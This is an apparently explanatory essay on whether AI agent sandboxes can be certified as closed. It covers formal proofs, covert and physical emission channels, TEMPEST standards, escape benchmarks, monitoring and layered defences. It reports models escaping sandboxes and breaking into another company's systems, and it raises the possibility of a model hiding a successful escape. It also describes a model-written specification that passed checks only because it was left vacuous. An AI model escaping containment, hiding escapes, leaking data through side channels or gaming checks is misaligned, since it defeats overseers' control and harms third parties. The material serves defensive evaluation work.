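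PocketFlow lets the agent take four kinds of action. Under the policy, the agent may read files only within its workspace, use only approved tools, and take no more than a set number of steps. Moon and Varshney first define an abstract machine and prove that no sequence of actions can make it break the policy. They then prove that every step of a more detailed model of the framework matches a step the abstract machine takes in response to the same action. Every run of the detailed model therefore matches a run of the abstract machine, so it obeys the policy too.

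Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, checked both parts and translated the verified code into Python. Language models had written the specifications and proofs. In four runs on two example agents, Dafny accepted every final proof, taking at most 2.5 seconds for each path through the program. The verification took far less effort than seL4's, but PocketFlow has only about 100 lines of code.

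The experiment also shows how a correct proof can be useless. One agent's job was to read approved documents, but the template for the safety rules had no place to record those reads. When the language model writing the rules could see the agent's code, it left the nearest equivalent, a list of tool calls, permanently empty. The rule that every recorded tool call must be approved was then true because no tool calls were ever recorded. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three checks that Moon and Varshney added to catch bad specifications.

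Their property is also narrower than noninterference. It restricts which actions the framework carries out, but not what an observer could learn from the permitted ones. An agent allowed to read either of two files could still send a message by choosing between them, if someone outside could see which one it read.

To apply the theorem to a real system, Moon and Varshney need an assumption they call *effect exclusivity*, meaning that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the typed action interface. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that can open a network connection some other way, or one that exploits a bug in Python or the operating system. The model of the framework also leaves out timing, side channels and hardware behaviour. Moon and Varshney recommend running the verified framework inside an ordinary sandbox to deal with what the proof leaves out. This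 is sensible, but it means the proof can't be the whole basis for certifying the sandbox.

The guarantee is also weaker when the approved tools let the agent do more. If one of them is a command shell, which lets the agent run almost any program, the proof shows little more than that the agent used an approved tool. Agents in cybersecurity evaluations usually need a shell, so the evaluator has to control what leaves the machine on which the commands run.

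### Airlock

In November, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues tried to build that kind of control in *Airlock* (2026). Their system runs the agent in one virtual machine and its supervising software in another, and uses a security feature of Arm processors to isolate the two from each other and from the host computer. The agent's machine has no network connection or disk that it can use by itself. It has to send every file and network request to the supervising machine, which checks the request against a policy, carries it out if permitted, and keeps a log. Passwords and access keys stay in the supervising machine.

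Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent may take over its entire virtual machine, including the operating system. The restrictions should still hold, because the processor's firmware enforces them from outside the virtual machine. For files and network connections, this design nearly makes effect exclusivity true by construction.

The slowdown depends on the work. Large transfers between the two virtual machines were 51% to 70% slower than transfers within one. Most file operations slowed by 14% or less, though writes that had to reach the disk immediately took two and a half times as long. These delays mattered less in practice because an agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. Over 12 realistic tasks, repeated six times each, the average time rose by 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. Keeping a tamper-proof copy of the log on an outside service raised it to 95.0 seconds.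 No commercial processor with the required feature was available, so all these figures come from a development board that imitated the feature in software.

Airlock is a design with a prototype, and nobody has proved that it works as intended. The certifier would have to trust the processor, its firmware and everything in the supervising machine, which includes a full Linux kernel. The agent's machine still has some contact with the host and shares hardware with it, and Abdollahi and colleagues do not claim to eliminate timing and covert channels. They also treat physical attacks as out of scope, along with the misuse of any outside service that the policy permits, such as the connection to the model.

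### The list that remains

Effect exclusivity is the claim that every external effect passes through the interface. Proving it requires showing that the interface contains every channel, which is also what the compiler of an inventory has to show. The seL4 proof also depends on a list. The list covers what the observer can see, which includes memory and registers but not caches or precise time, and what has to be true of the hardware, the start-up code and the configuration. The proof does not cover a channel missing from the model, just as a certifier would miss a channel left out of an inventory.

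Supporters of proof can accept this and still argue that proof improves the list. Nobody has to keep searching for channels within the model, no matter how many operations the kernel has or how they combine. The remaining assumptions are few enough to write down, and an evaluator can check many of them directly, such as whether devices have access to memory. Murray and colleagues call checking the assumptions "a much simpler job" than establishing information-flow security from scratch.

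They are probably right, though the list is short partly because some of its items are very broad. "The hardware works as modelled" takes up one line and covers every cache and register in the processor. Murray and colleagues also describe several of their own assumptions as implicit, including the one about external devices, and somebody had to notice these before anyone could check them. But once an assumption is written down, other people can work on it. The hardware assumption has already led to a specific set of requirements for processor designers, and to at least one open-source processor built to meet them.

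## The case that no running computer is closed

The proofs for seL4 leave out heat, power use, radio emissions and sound. These effects are also the basis for a broader objection to certification. A computer can't run without exchanging energy with its surroundings, and energy can carry information, so nobody could truthfully certify a running sandbox as closed. If the objection is right, it applies to every computer, however good its software.

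### Power in, heat out

A computer turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat. The heat has to escape, or the machine gets hotter until it stops working. If no heat could escape, a server that draws 1,000 watts and weighs 20 kilograms would warm by about 4°C a minute, assuming its materials take an average of 700 joules to warm one kilogram by one degree. After 15 minutes it would be more than 60°C hotter.

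A battery inside the boundary would remove the need for a power cable, but the computer would still need to lose heat. A laptop running on its battery inside a large vacuum flask would be nearly isolated thermodynamically. If it used only 20 watts, it might run for most of an hour before overheating. Many evaluations take longer, and the agent needs its connection to the model throughout.

A pipe that brings in chilled water makes a computer thermodynamically open, just as a fan does. If the coolant circulates entirely inside the boundary and loses its heat through a metal wall, only energy crosses the boundary and the computer is closed. The distinction matters little for containment, because in either case the heat can vary with what the computer is doing.

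### What Landauer's bound proves

The physicist Rolf Landauer gave the objection a more fundamental basis in 1961. He argued that erasing information always releases some heat. For one bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average heat Q is at least

Q ≥ kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 K, or 27°C, this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

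Ordinary computers erase information constantly, even when nobody deletes anything. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate, a circuit whose output is 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, and the gate keeps no record of which.

Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2023), in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, give the modern version of the bound. For a system in contact with one or more heat baths (surroundings that absorb heat at a fixed temperature),

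Σ Qᵢ / kTᵢ ≥ −ΔS

Here Qᵢ is the heat that flows into bath i, Tᵢ is its temperature, and ΔS is the change in the system's entropy, which measures uncertainty about its state. Erasing a random bit lowers its entropy from ln 2 to 0, which gives Landauer's figure. If the bit was already certain to be 0, its entropy doesn't fall, and the bound allows erasure without releasing any heat.

Real machines use far more energy than this. The energy figures below come from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023).

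| Operation | Energy in joules | Multiple of the bound for one bit at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | About 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | About 50 million |
| Accessing one bit in main memory | About 5 × 10⁻¹² | About 1.7 billion |

*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives a lower estimate, about 10⁻¹⁷ joules for a single switch, which is still some 3,500 times the bound.

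Landauer's bound shows that an isolated computer can't keep erasing random bits at a steady temperature, even with perfect components. But the heat it requires a computer to give off is tiny. A machine that erased a billion billion random bits every second would have to give off only about 3 milliwatts, whereas a large AI chip gives off several hundred watts.

Wolpert and colleagues call the bound "almost useless" for analysing real computers. It can even be zero, because a machine that repeats the same calculation on similar inputs may end each cycle with as much entropy as it started with. Most of the heat from a real computer has other causes. The computer has to finish in a limited time and follow a repeating clock, and Wolpert and colleagues explain that each constraint increases the energy it uses. Engineers could in principle build reversible computers, which avoid erasing information,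 but these would still use that extra energy.

The warm air behind a server already shows that it isn't isolated, so the objection hardly needs Landauer's bound. The bound also sets a minimum amount of heat that doesn't depend on whether a particular bit was 0 or 1, so it doesn't tell us what an observer could learn from the heat. The power use of real chips does often depend on the data, but this is because different data and different programs make different numbers of transistors switch.

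### Why an energy account cannot settle the question

An evaluator might hope to show that nothing had leaked by metering everything that crosses the boundary. Over any period,

energy in = energy out + change in stored energy

Even if the energy measured entering the sandbox matches the energy measured leaving it, a signal could have escaped unnoticed unless the meters are implausibly good. If they are accurate to 1% and the sandbox uses 1,000 watts, the comparison could be off by 10 watts. A mobile phone can work with a radio signal of about a trillionth of a watt, which is ten trillion times smaller than that error.

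Perfect meters wouldn't solve the problem either, because the timing of the energy can carry information. Suppose someone measures the heat leaving a sandbox during two runs:

| Second | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 joules | 1,001 joules |
| 2 | 999 joules | 1,001 joules |
| 3 | 1,001 joules | 999 joules |
| 4 | 999 joules | 999 joules |
| Total | 4,000 joules | 4,000 joules |

If 4,000 joules of electricity went in each time, both energy accounts balance. But an observer who measures the heat second by second can tell the runs apart, and if the difference depends on something the agent has read, the observer can learn about it from the heat.

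Checking a sandbox for missing data won't reveal a leak, because information can be copied out while the original stays in place. Energy is conserved, so a system that leaks energy has less of it afterwards, just as a till has less money after a theft.

A large flow of energy can also be harmless. If a computer gave off a constant 1,000 watts whatever the agent did, an observer could learn nothing about the agent from its heat. The earlier condition for no outgoing information, I(E′; S | E) = 0, has no energy term. Thermodynamic closure is too weak for containment, as the phone in the waterproof pouch showed. Isolation would be strong enough, but no computer can stay isolated for long, and requiring isolation would rule out even a plugged-in electric heater.

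### Physical channels that people have found

Engineers have known since the Second World War that these effects can reveal secrets. Bell Labs, the research arm of the US telephone company, supplied the Army with a cipher machine called the 131-B2 mixer, then noticed that it gave off signals related to the messages it was encrypting. According to a declassified history on the US Department of Defense website, Bell engineers recorded signals for about an hour from a building some 80 feet from an Army cipher centre in New York. Three or four hours later, they had recovered about 75% of the text.

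Researchers have since described several kinds of physical channel:

- **Electromagnetic:** In 1985, Wim van Eck published an analysis showing that radio emissions from a computer monitor could reveal its picture hundreds of metres away.
- **Power:** The electricity that a machine draws can fluctuate with the data it is processing, as investigators found with cipher machines in the 1950s.
- **Acoustic:** The sound of a cipher machine could reveal the original text to a microphone close by.
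- **Optical:** Indicator lights on some equipment flicker in step with the data passing through it.
- **Thermal:** In 2015, researchers used heat to pass data between nearby computers that had no network connection.

Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher equipment, also lists magnetic fields and vibrations through the ground or building. In 2018, researchers showed that slowly changing magnetic fields could carry data out of a metal enclosure that blocks ordinary radio signals.

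### Shielding, distance and measured limits

Bell Labs suggested three remedies for the mixer: shielding it, filtering its cables, and masking its signals with others. Cipher Machines and Cryptology, another history website, reports that when the engineers enclosed the machine completely, it had trouble getting rid of its heat and was heavy and hard to maintain. The Army rejected it and instead told its communications centres to control the area for at least 100 feet around them.

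Specialists in the field that grew out of this work, codenamed TEMPEST, take for granted that equipment emits. In *Compromised emissions*, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) says that every electrically operated device that processes data unavoidably gives off electromagnetic radiation, because of the laws of physics. The BSI is concerned only with emissions from which someone could reconstruct unencrypted classified information. Whether an attacker can do so depends largely on how strong the emissions are at the attacker's location.

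The German rules therefore limit how strong a signal an attacker could receive at the edge of the controlled area. BSI's *The National Zoning Model of Emission Security* measures distance and shielding on the same scale. A metal enclosure that weakens a signal as much as 100 metres of open air counts as 100 metres. Brick, concrete, glass and wood provide very little shielding.

The greater this equivalent distance, the more a device may emit. BSI's *Availability of shielded devices* sets these minimum requirements, where Level A devices emit the least and Zone 3 devices the most:

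| Equivalent distance to the edge of the controlled area | For information up to SECRET | For information up to CONFIDENTIAL |
|---|---|---|
| Over 8 and up to 20 metres | Level A device | Zone 1 device |
| Over 20 and up to 100 metres | Zone 1 device | Zone 2 device |
| Over 100 and up to 1,000 metres | Zone 2 device | Zone 3 device |
| Over 1,000 metres | Zone 3 device | Zone 3 device |

Many ordinary computers already qualify as Zone 3 devices without changes. This makes sense because doubling the distance from a transmitter in open air cuts the received power to about a quarter, so a signal at 1,000 metres has roughly 1/16,000 of the power it had at 8 metres. The power never reaches zero, but the signal can become too weak to distinguish from background noise.

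Distance is less reliable protection where there are wires and pipes. BSI's *Division of buildings and properties into zones* warns that power cables, air-conditioning ducts and cooling pipes can pick up emissions and carry them much further than they would travel through air. A computer needs these connections for power and cooling. BSI requires sole control over them throughout the controlled area. Where that isn't possible, as in a shared building, the user needs Level A equipment or a shielded enclosure with filters on every outgoing line.

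Every individual device has to pass an emission test before it handles classified information. The approval covers a specific combination of devices, such as a computer with its screen, mouse and keyboard. According to BSI's *Glossary*, replacing any of them creates an untested combination.

American certificates also depend on measured limits. When the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, certifies a product, it states that the manufacturer has shown that the product meets a 1992 test standard and has suitable manufacturing controls. Under the standard, a partly declassified copy of which was published by Cryptome (1999), testers must record any emission that correlates with the data, but they usually don't have to work out whether an emission below the limit could reveal anything. Certification therefore doesn't rule out slight leaks. The standard covers only electromagnetic emissions.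 For secure rooms, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) set separate ratings and tests for sound.

A measured limit still requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. The US Air Force's *Emission Security* (2005) aims to keep revealing emissions within an "inspectable space", roughly the area where the owner could find and remove a listening device, and requires protection to be proportional to the threat. Some checks are much weaker than a measurement. STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026), a checklist for US defence sites, mainly checks whether someone has properly considered and documented the risk. It requires a certified specialist to evaluate the site only where the rules call for it.

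### How much of the objection survives

Physicists often treat a system as isolated, although they know that none is. They mean that whatever crosses the boundary is too small to affect the result during the experiment. An evaluator could likewise call a sandbox closed if leakage stays below a stated limit for a stated time, since no container meets a standard of zero leakage.

The comparison is less useful for choosing the limit. A vacuum flask still works if it loses 1% of its heat, but if a sandbox leaks 1% of its data, that may be the only part that mattered. A typical encryption key is 32 bytes, about 0.000003% of a gigabyte. The limit for a sandbox would therefore have to be set in bits rather than watts or percentages.

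Another reply is that an emission does no harm unless someone or something receives it. This reply is strong if the concern is that an agent will act outside the sandbox. An agent with ordinary internet access can delete a file on a distant server, but it can't do that by warming the room unless another machine responds to the temperature by deleting the file. The models in the incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026 used ordinary network connections, so a laboratory with limited time should check those before it checks fan noise.

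The reply is weaker for secrets, because receiving them doesn't require special equipment such as an aerial. Data centres routinely record temperatures and power use, and anyone who can read those records can learn whatever they reveal. The records may also outlast the evaluation, so somebody could analyse them years later.

Emission standards also deal mainly with equipment that leaks by accident. An agent controls much of what its computer does, so it could in principle produce stronger or more regular emissions than the equipment showed in its test. Even if current agents don't do this, certification would have to test for the worst emissions an agent could make the hardware produce. A device that passed while doing ordinary office work might fail those tests.

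The direction of each path matters too, though energy and information don't always travel the same way. Electricity flows into a sandbox, but anyone who can measure the current outside may learn how hard the computer is working. Heat flows out, but a temperature sensor inside can reveal something about the room. An evaluator who cares only about leaks can ignore purely inbound effects, but they matter if the agent shouldn't learn about its surroundings. An outbound path with no reply can still leak a secret, but it is less useful to an agent because the agent can't receive instructions or find out whether anyone got its message.

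Even after these replies, the objection rules out certifying that nothing at all can leave a running sandbox. A certificate could still give a maximum level for each kind of emission, at a stated distance and for specific equipment. Governments have issued certificates for electromagnetic emissions on roughly those terms for decades, under the same physical constraints.

Such a certificate would be easier to obtain for some sandboxes than for others. A laboratory that runs its sandbox on its own computers, in the middle of a large site it controls, could rely on distance for much of the protection. In a rented data centre, another customer's machine may be a metre away, on the same power supply and cooling system. The German zones begin at 8 metres. The evaluator would not have that distance or sole control over the cables and pipes, so it would need specially shielded equipment or a different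 building.

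## The case for continual testing instead of a one-time certificate

BSI's approval no longer covers a computer once somebody replaces its keyboard, and the software in and around a sandbox changes far more often than a keyboard does. People who favour continual testing therefore want operators to keep checking a sandbox and watch what the agents do inside it.

### Why a certificate would go out of date

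In an August 2026 technical report on an incident in which its models got out of a sandbox and broke into another company's systems, OpenAI wrote that "it is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once." An invariant is a property that should always hold, such as the absence of any route from the sandbox to the internet. According to OpenAI, gaps often appear by accident. Several seemingly unrelated changes may together create one over days or weeks, or someone may change a system without realising that security depends on it.

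Suppose that accidents of this kind break one of a sandbox's protections after 100 days on average. Nobody notices until the next check, which always finds the fault and leads to an immediate repair. With one check a year, the protection would be broken for about 270 days of the year on average, compared with about two days if the checks were daily.

A sandbox can also become unsafe even if nothing inside it changes. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, gives the example that somebody may register a real website under the name an evaluation uses for its fictional target. Irregular, which had unintentionally left internet access on in some of its own tests, now wants evaluators to recheck their evaluations before every run. It has also promised an open white paper on best practices, which does not seem to have come out by early December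 2026.

### What laboratories now ask for

On August 31, 2026, Anthropic published rules that put much of this view into practice. They apply to outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The rules require a sealed sandbox, a single connection to the model's API, a check before every evaluation, and several kinds of testing and supervision. Anthropic introduced them after concluding that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

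Before an evaluation begins, the model has to look for weaknesses in its own sandbox. It first studies the configuration and then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, there is no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. Anthropic wants this testing to be lengthy because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, so even a rare failure has many chances to happen.

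The evaluator must also confirm that the task can be solved, since agents given an impossible task often look for another way to finish it. The prompt must state limits as instructions, not as claims about the environment. "You should not access the internet" still applies in a misconfigured sandbox, but "You do not have internet access" becomes false. Anthropic thinks a false statement of this kind may have led its models to doubt that the systems they had reached were real.

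A monitor follows the model's thinking, actions and network activity during each run. If the model exceeds the permitted scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run. When an evaluation needs internet access, Anthropic and the evaluator have to work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

In its changes, OpenAI assumes that an agent may take over any single program, service or machine. High-risk code from its models must now run in a virtual machine behind two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding computer cluster. Other controls should prevent a compromised program from changing its own network boundary. OpenAI is adding automated probers that regularly test whether the controls work, and it is developing tools that use its own models to search for weaknesses, with the aim of searching continuously.

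OpenAI is also extending a system that monitors what models write while they reason. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models broke into the other company's systems. That is encouraging, although OpenAI reached this conclusion after the break-in, when it knew what to look for.

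Government bodies have also moved toward continual testing. After an incident of its own, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs evaluations (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). By October 1 it was ready to resume most of the work. In the same month, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA set out ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), including testing the monitors themselves and verifying containment before agents resume work after an incident. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) also recommends that organisations test their emergency shutdown procedures, and warns them not to rely solely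 on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

### Sandboxes built for escape attempts

Asking a model to escape is safe only if a successful escape does no harm. AISI's open-source program Inspect is a harness for running evaluations, and in 2025 AISI released the Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit, a set of plugins for isolating the agents under test. It has since used Inspect to build SandboxEscapeBench, a standard set of escape tests introduced in AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*.

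Each test puts one sandbox inside another, with a container running inside a hardened virtual machine. A container separates programs from the rest of a computer but lets them share its operating system's kernel. The researchers place a short secret text, called a flag, in the virtual machine, where the agent can't read it without leaving the container. An agent that submits the flag has escaped the container but is still inside the virtual machine.

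*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes 18 tasks, each with a known type of weakness that the researchers planted. Four tasks concern the software that manages groups of containers, eight the software that runs them, and six the kernel. Their difficulty ranges from level 1 to level 5. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads or writes) per attempt.

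OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each escaped in about half of their attempts. They did well on levels 1 and 2, which would take a security professional less than half an hour, and succeeded 40% of the time on level 3. Neither solved any task at level 4 or 5. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

These results were soon out of date. In April 2026, less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which solved every task at least once in five attempts. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding. Some of the improvement may have come from a larger limit of 100 million tokens, but an agent outside a benchmark might also have a large token limit. The public tasks can no longer show whether a newer model is better, though AISI keeps a private set.

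This is good evidence that a certificate can become outdated even if the sandbox doesn't change. An evaluator who knew about a level 5 weakness in November 2025 might have judged it too difficult for any available model to use, but by April that judgement would have been wrong.

The scores don't show how often a model would escape from a well-built sandbox, because these containers were deliberately weak. The tests also exclude hardware side channels, escapes from virtual machines and attempts to persuade staff. But during development, models found four ways to reach the flag that Marchand and colleagues had not intended. The researchers noticed these paths by reading the transcripts of successful attempts, and then closed them. A channel inventory written beforehand by the same team would presumably have omitted them.

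### Probes that should fail

Evaluators can also run a much quicker check each time a sandbox starts. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes an agent system for personal computers that tests its own confinement before the model receives any input. The process that will run the agent tries to write a file outside the sandbox, read another, connect to a forbidden network address and reach the program that supervises it. If any of these attempts succeeds, the system does not start.

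Such probes test the sandbox's actual behavior, while a review of its settings shows only how it is meant to behave. A network probe could catch internet access left on by mistake. But the probe would also fail to connect if the computer at the other end was switched off, so a faulty sandbox would seem sound. Evaluators can guard against this by running the same probe from outside the sandbox, where it should succeed. Even reliable probes cover only the paths someone chose to test, and a check at start-up misses anything that changes later.

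Fokou also tested the controls that approve or block an agent's actions by sending them 280 harmful requests directly, without using a model. The default configuration blocked 98.9% of the requests, letting about three through, and the strictest configuration blocked all of them. The results of a test like this don't depend on whether a model is willing or able to attack, but they do depend on which requests the tester chose.

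### How much the evidence supports

An evaluator may have thousands of test results and still not know what they support. Singh and colleagues propose grading the evidence for a stated claim as strong, moderate, weak, absent or unclear on each of fifteen dimensions. These include containment, reproducibility and observability, which is whether the records capture what reviewers need to know. Containment is graded strong only if somebody has tested both the boundary and the means of intervening. It is graded moderate if the documents describe a plausible boundary but the testing is incomplete.

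For a claim D, let Rel(D) be the set of dimensions whose failure would be enough to invalidate the argument, and let e(d) be the grade for dimension d. The support for the claim, L(D), can be no stronger than the lowest of these grades:

L(D) = min e(d), for all d in Rel(D)

For this purpose, "unclear" counts as "absent". Singh and colleagues give the example of an agent that performs well with simulated websites and tools. The records may be strong on observability and reproducibility, but without evidence that the permission controls would contain the agent when it has real accounts, support for the claim that it is safe with them is absent. Similarly, thousands of clean sandbox runs can't make up for never having tested the emergency stop.

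The rule limits what an evaluator may claim, but it doesn't give a probability of escape. Singh and colleagues also caution that strong grades on every dimension would not prove the claim.

### What a passed test leaves open

When a model fails to escape, the evaluator learns that one tester with a particular budget did not find a way out, but one may still exist. Marchand and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in tokens raised the overall success rate by roughly the same amount, so a sandbox that holds at one budget may fail at a larger one. They warn against treating a lack of successes at a given budget as evidence that no weakness exists.

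A test may also find no escape because the model stopped trying. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stopped before reaching its token limit in 92% of its failed attempts, while Opus 4.5 never did. Anthropic asks the model to report a successful escape, but a model might hide one to keep the route for later use. This is one reason humans supervise the tests closely.

SandboxEscapeBench counts only retrieving the flag as success, so it would not detect a message leaked through timing or heat. Somebody has to think of those channels before testing for them, just as they would before listing them in an inventory.

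Rare failures are difficult to find even when the tester knows what to look for. Irregular's incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Suppose a sandbox fails in exactly 1 run in 10,000. The chance that 1,000 test runs all pass is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

A tester would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Irregular typically has two or three days for an assessment, which involves thousands of simulations across several models.

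Monitoring can miss failures too. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for runs in which its models had reached real systems, and reported three incidents in July. In August it found more transcripts of runs with internet access that the search had missed, including one that showed a fourth incident, from January. Live monitoring is harder in cyber evaluations because the agent is supposed to carry out attacks. According to Irregular, most existing tools flag these legitimate attacks as well.

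### Independent layers

Supporters of continual testing can argue that no single barrier or test has to be perfect. OpenAI wants several overlapping and independent controls for each security objective, so that an agent has to defeat all of them. If two independent layers each fail in 1 run out of 100, both should fail together in 1 run out of 10,000.

The benefit is much smaller if the layers can fail for the same reason. Let c be the chance that a shared cause defeats every layer at once, and let q be the chance that any one layer fails when the shared cause is absent. With n layers, the chance that all of them fail is

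c + (1 − c)qⁿ

In the table, each layer fails in 1 run out of 100 overall, but the proportion of those failures with a shared cause varies.

| Number of layers | No shared cause | 1% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 5,000 | About 1 in 900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 9,900 | About 1 in 1,000 |

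If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, the second layer makes the sandbox about nine times safer instead of a hundred times safer. A third layer adds very little, and no number of layers could reduce the risk below 1 in 1,000.

Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook. Singh and colleagues warn that controls relying on the same sensor, clock or source of authority can fail together. Their example is a stop command stuck in the same blocked queue as the commands it is meant to stop. Two firewalls may look independent even though one person configured both from the same incorrect diagram. A monitor told that the sandbox is offline may miss signs that it isn't.

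The agent can cause several layers to fail together, even if the layers have no parts in common. Suppose 99 out of 100 models can't get through either of two layers, and the hundredth can get through both. Each layer alone fails against 1 model in 100, and so do the two combined, which means the second layer adds nothing. It helps if getting through each layer takes different abilities, but a model unusually good at finding one kind of weakness is probably good at finding others.

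One layer can also hide another's failure. If the inner layer breaks but the outer one holds, a test of the whole sandbox will still pass, and the evaluator may go on believing that both layers work. An agent that gets through the inner layer unnoticed then has time to look for a way through the outer one. Evaluators therefore have to test each layer separately, for example by starting some probes between the two.

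## Whether anyone can know that the list is complete

Listing, proof and continual testing all rely on a list, whether of channels, assumptions or paths to try. Their supporters disagree about whether anyone could know that the list is complete. The people who began the search for channels had doubts about this too.

### What the founders conceded

Lampson had good reason to doubt that anyone could list every channel rigorously. His examples of leaks were the ones he had thought of himself and two that A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories supplied. One of Fraser's examples used file locks, and the other used a program's effect on the computer's speed. The effect on speed is the only example that fits Lampson's definition of a covert channel, so without Fraser's help, the paper that introduced the term might not have listed any covert channels.

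Kemmerer couldn't guarantee a complete list either, partly because a matrix can be no better than the description it comes from. He warned that an English description or a formal specification "cannot uncover all channels", so analysts should also examine the code. In his example, the formal specification contained an attribute that the English version left out. Even in code, an ordinary instruction can change a hardware register or the system's record of what is in memory, even if neither appears in the instruction. Kemmerer also assumed a single processor that runs one process at a time, which is no longer true of most servers.

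The National Computer Security Center was not much more confident. It wrote that the analysis assures the discovery of "(hopefully all)" illicit ways to leak information.

### A proof that missed the disk quota

Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, recalls learning about covert channels at a meeting at MITRE, an American research organisation. He had just proved that an experimental security kernel satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model, which gives each program and file a security level. Roughly, a program may not read files above its level or write to files below it, so secret data should never move to a lower level. At the meeting, the kernel's designer, Lee Schiller, explained that a program at a high level could signal to one at a lower level by using up the disk quota, which Millen found "profoundly disturbing".

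The proof was correct. The model has rules for reading and writing files, but the amount of free disk space isn't a file, so the lower-level program broke no rule when it found that the space had run out. Schiller knew how the kernel shared out the disk, so he could see a channel that the proof could not represent.

A proof of noninterference would have failed here if the model included the remaining space in what the lower-level program could see. An analyst still has to decide what each observer can see, and Millen describes finding the right "view" as the main practical difficulty with the method. Marking too much as visible produces false alarms, and leaving out the quota reproduces Millen's original result.

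### Three meanings of "complete"

A certifier who says that a channel inventory is complete could mean any of these:

- **Complete relative to a model:** the inventory contains every channel that exists in a particular description of the system.
- **Complete relative to known kinds:** it contains every channel in the real system that belongs to a kind people have already described.
- **Complete in fact:** it contains every channel there is.

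A search, a proof and a test support these claims to different degrees.

| Claim | Search | Proof | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete relative to a model | Good support, if the analyst checks every entry | Can establish it | Can expose an omission |
| Complete relative to known kinds | Some support, one kind at a time | Can establish it only for kinds in an accurate model | Some support, and can expose an omission |
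| Complete in fact | Cannot establish it | Cannot establish it | Can expose an omission but cannot establish it |

Proof is the strongest method for establishing the first claim but does little to establish the third, because it covers only what has been described. A test runs on the actual machine, including any parts that nobody described. Finding one unexpected channel shows that the inventory is incomplete in fact, but no number of failed attempts to find one can show that it is complete.

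Most certifiers would probably want to make the claim about known kinds, which needs a date and an agreed list of kinds. That list is harder to write than it sounds. Millen mentions a channel that used the movement of a disk's arm. One researcher called it a timing channel with a storage exploitation, and Millen jokes that it may have been the reverse. A certifier who checks storage channels and timing channels separately could easily omit such a channel from each check, assuming it belongs in the other.

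### A kind that earlier lists had missed

In January 2018, researchers disclosed a kind of channel that processor designers had overlooked. Fast processors save time through speculative execution, which means guessing which instructions will come next and carrying them out early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results and restores its registers, but the discarded work can leave traces in caches and other hidden parts of the chip, and those traces can affect timing. According to *Spectre Attacks* (2018), people had assumed that wrong guesses had no security implications because the processor undid their effects.

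Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019), in *Spectre is here to stay*, write that "top minds" had overlooked these flaws for decades. They worked at Google on the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. They found that the rules of a programming language could no longer stop one website's code from reading another's data inside the same process, and Chrome moved websites into separate processes instead.

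Mcilroy and colleagues don't regard the flaws as ordinary bugs, since the processors were doing what their specifications required. A specification covers only the registers and memory that a program is supposed to see. The chip also has a hidden internal state, and many hidden states can correspond to the same visible one. If the chip runs faster in some hidden states than in others, a program with a clock may be able to tell them apart. They show that this can happen even in a simple, fully predictable machine, so the complexity of modern chips isn't the only cause.

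Caches and timing were familiar long before 2018, and a careful inventory might well have listed the cache. But analysts had assumed that timing could reveal only the computations a program was meant to perform, so they could study the program and protect its sensitive parts. Speculative execution exposed data from computations that, according to the specification, never took place. Kemmerer's matrix could have had a row for the cache and still lacked a column for speculative execution.

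Proofs had the same gap. Programmers who write encryption software try to keep secrets out of anything that affects timing, and they have tools to check that they have succeeded. These checks rely on a list of what can affect timing, and *Granite* explains that Spectre and Meltdown, the best-known processor flaws of 2018, involved effects missing from that list. The list could also be wrong about simpler things, such as multiplication. The encryption library HACL\* assumes that multiplying two whole numbers always takes the same time, which is false on some processors.

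### Lists that a proof can check

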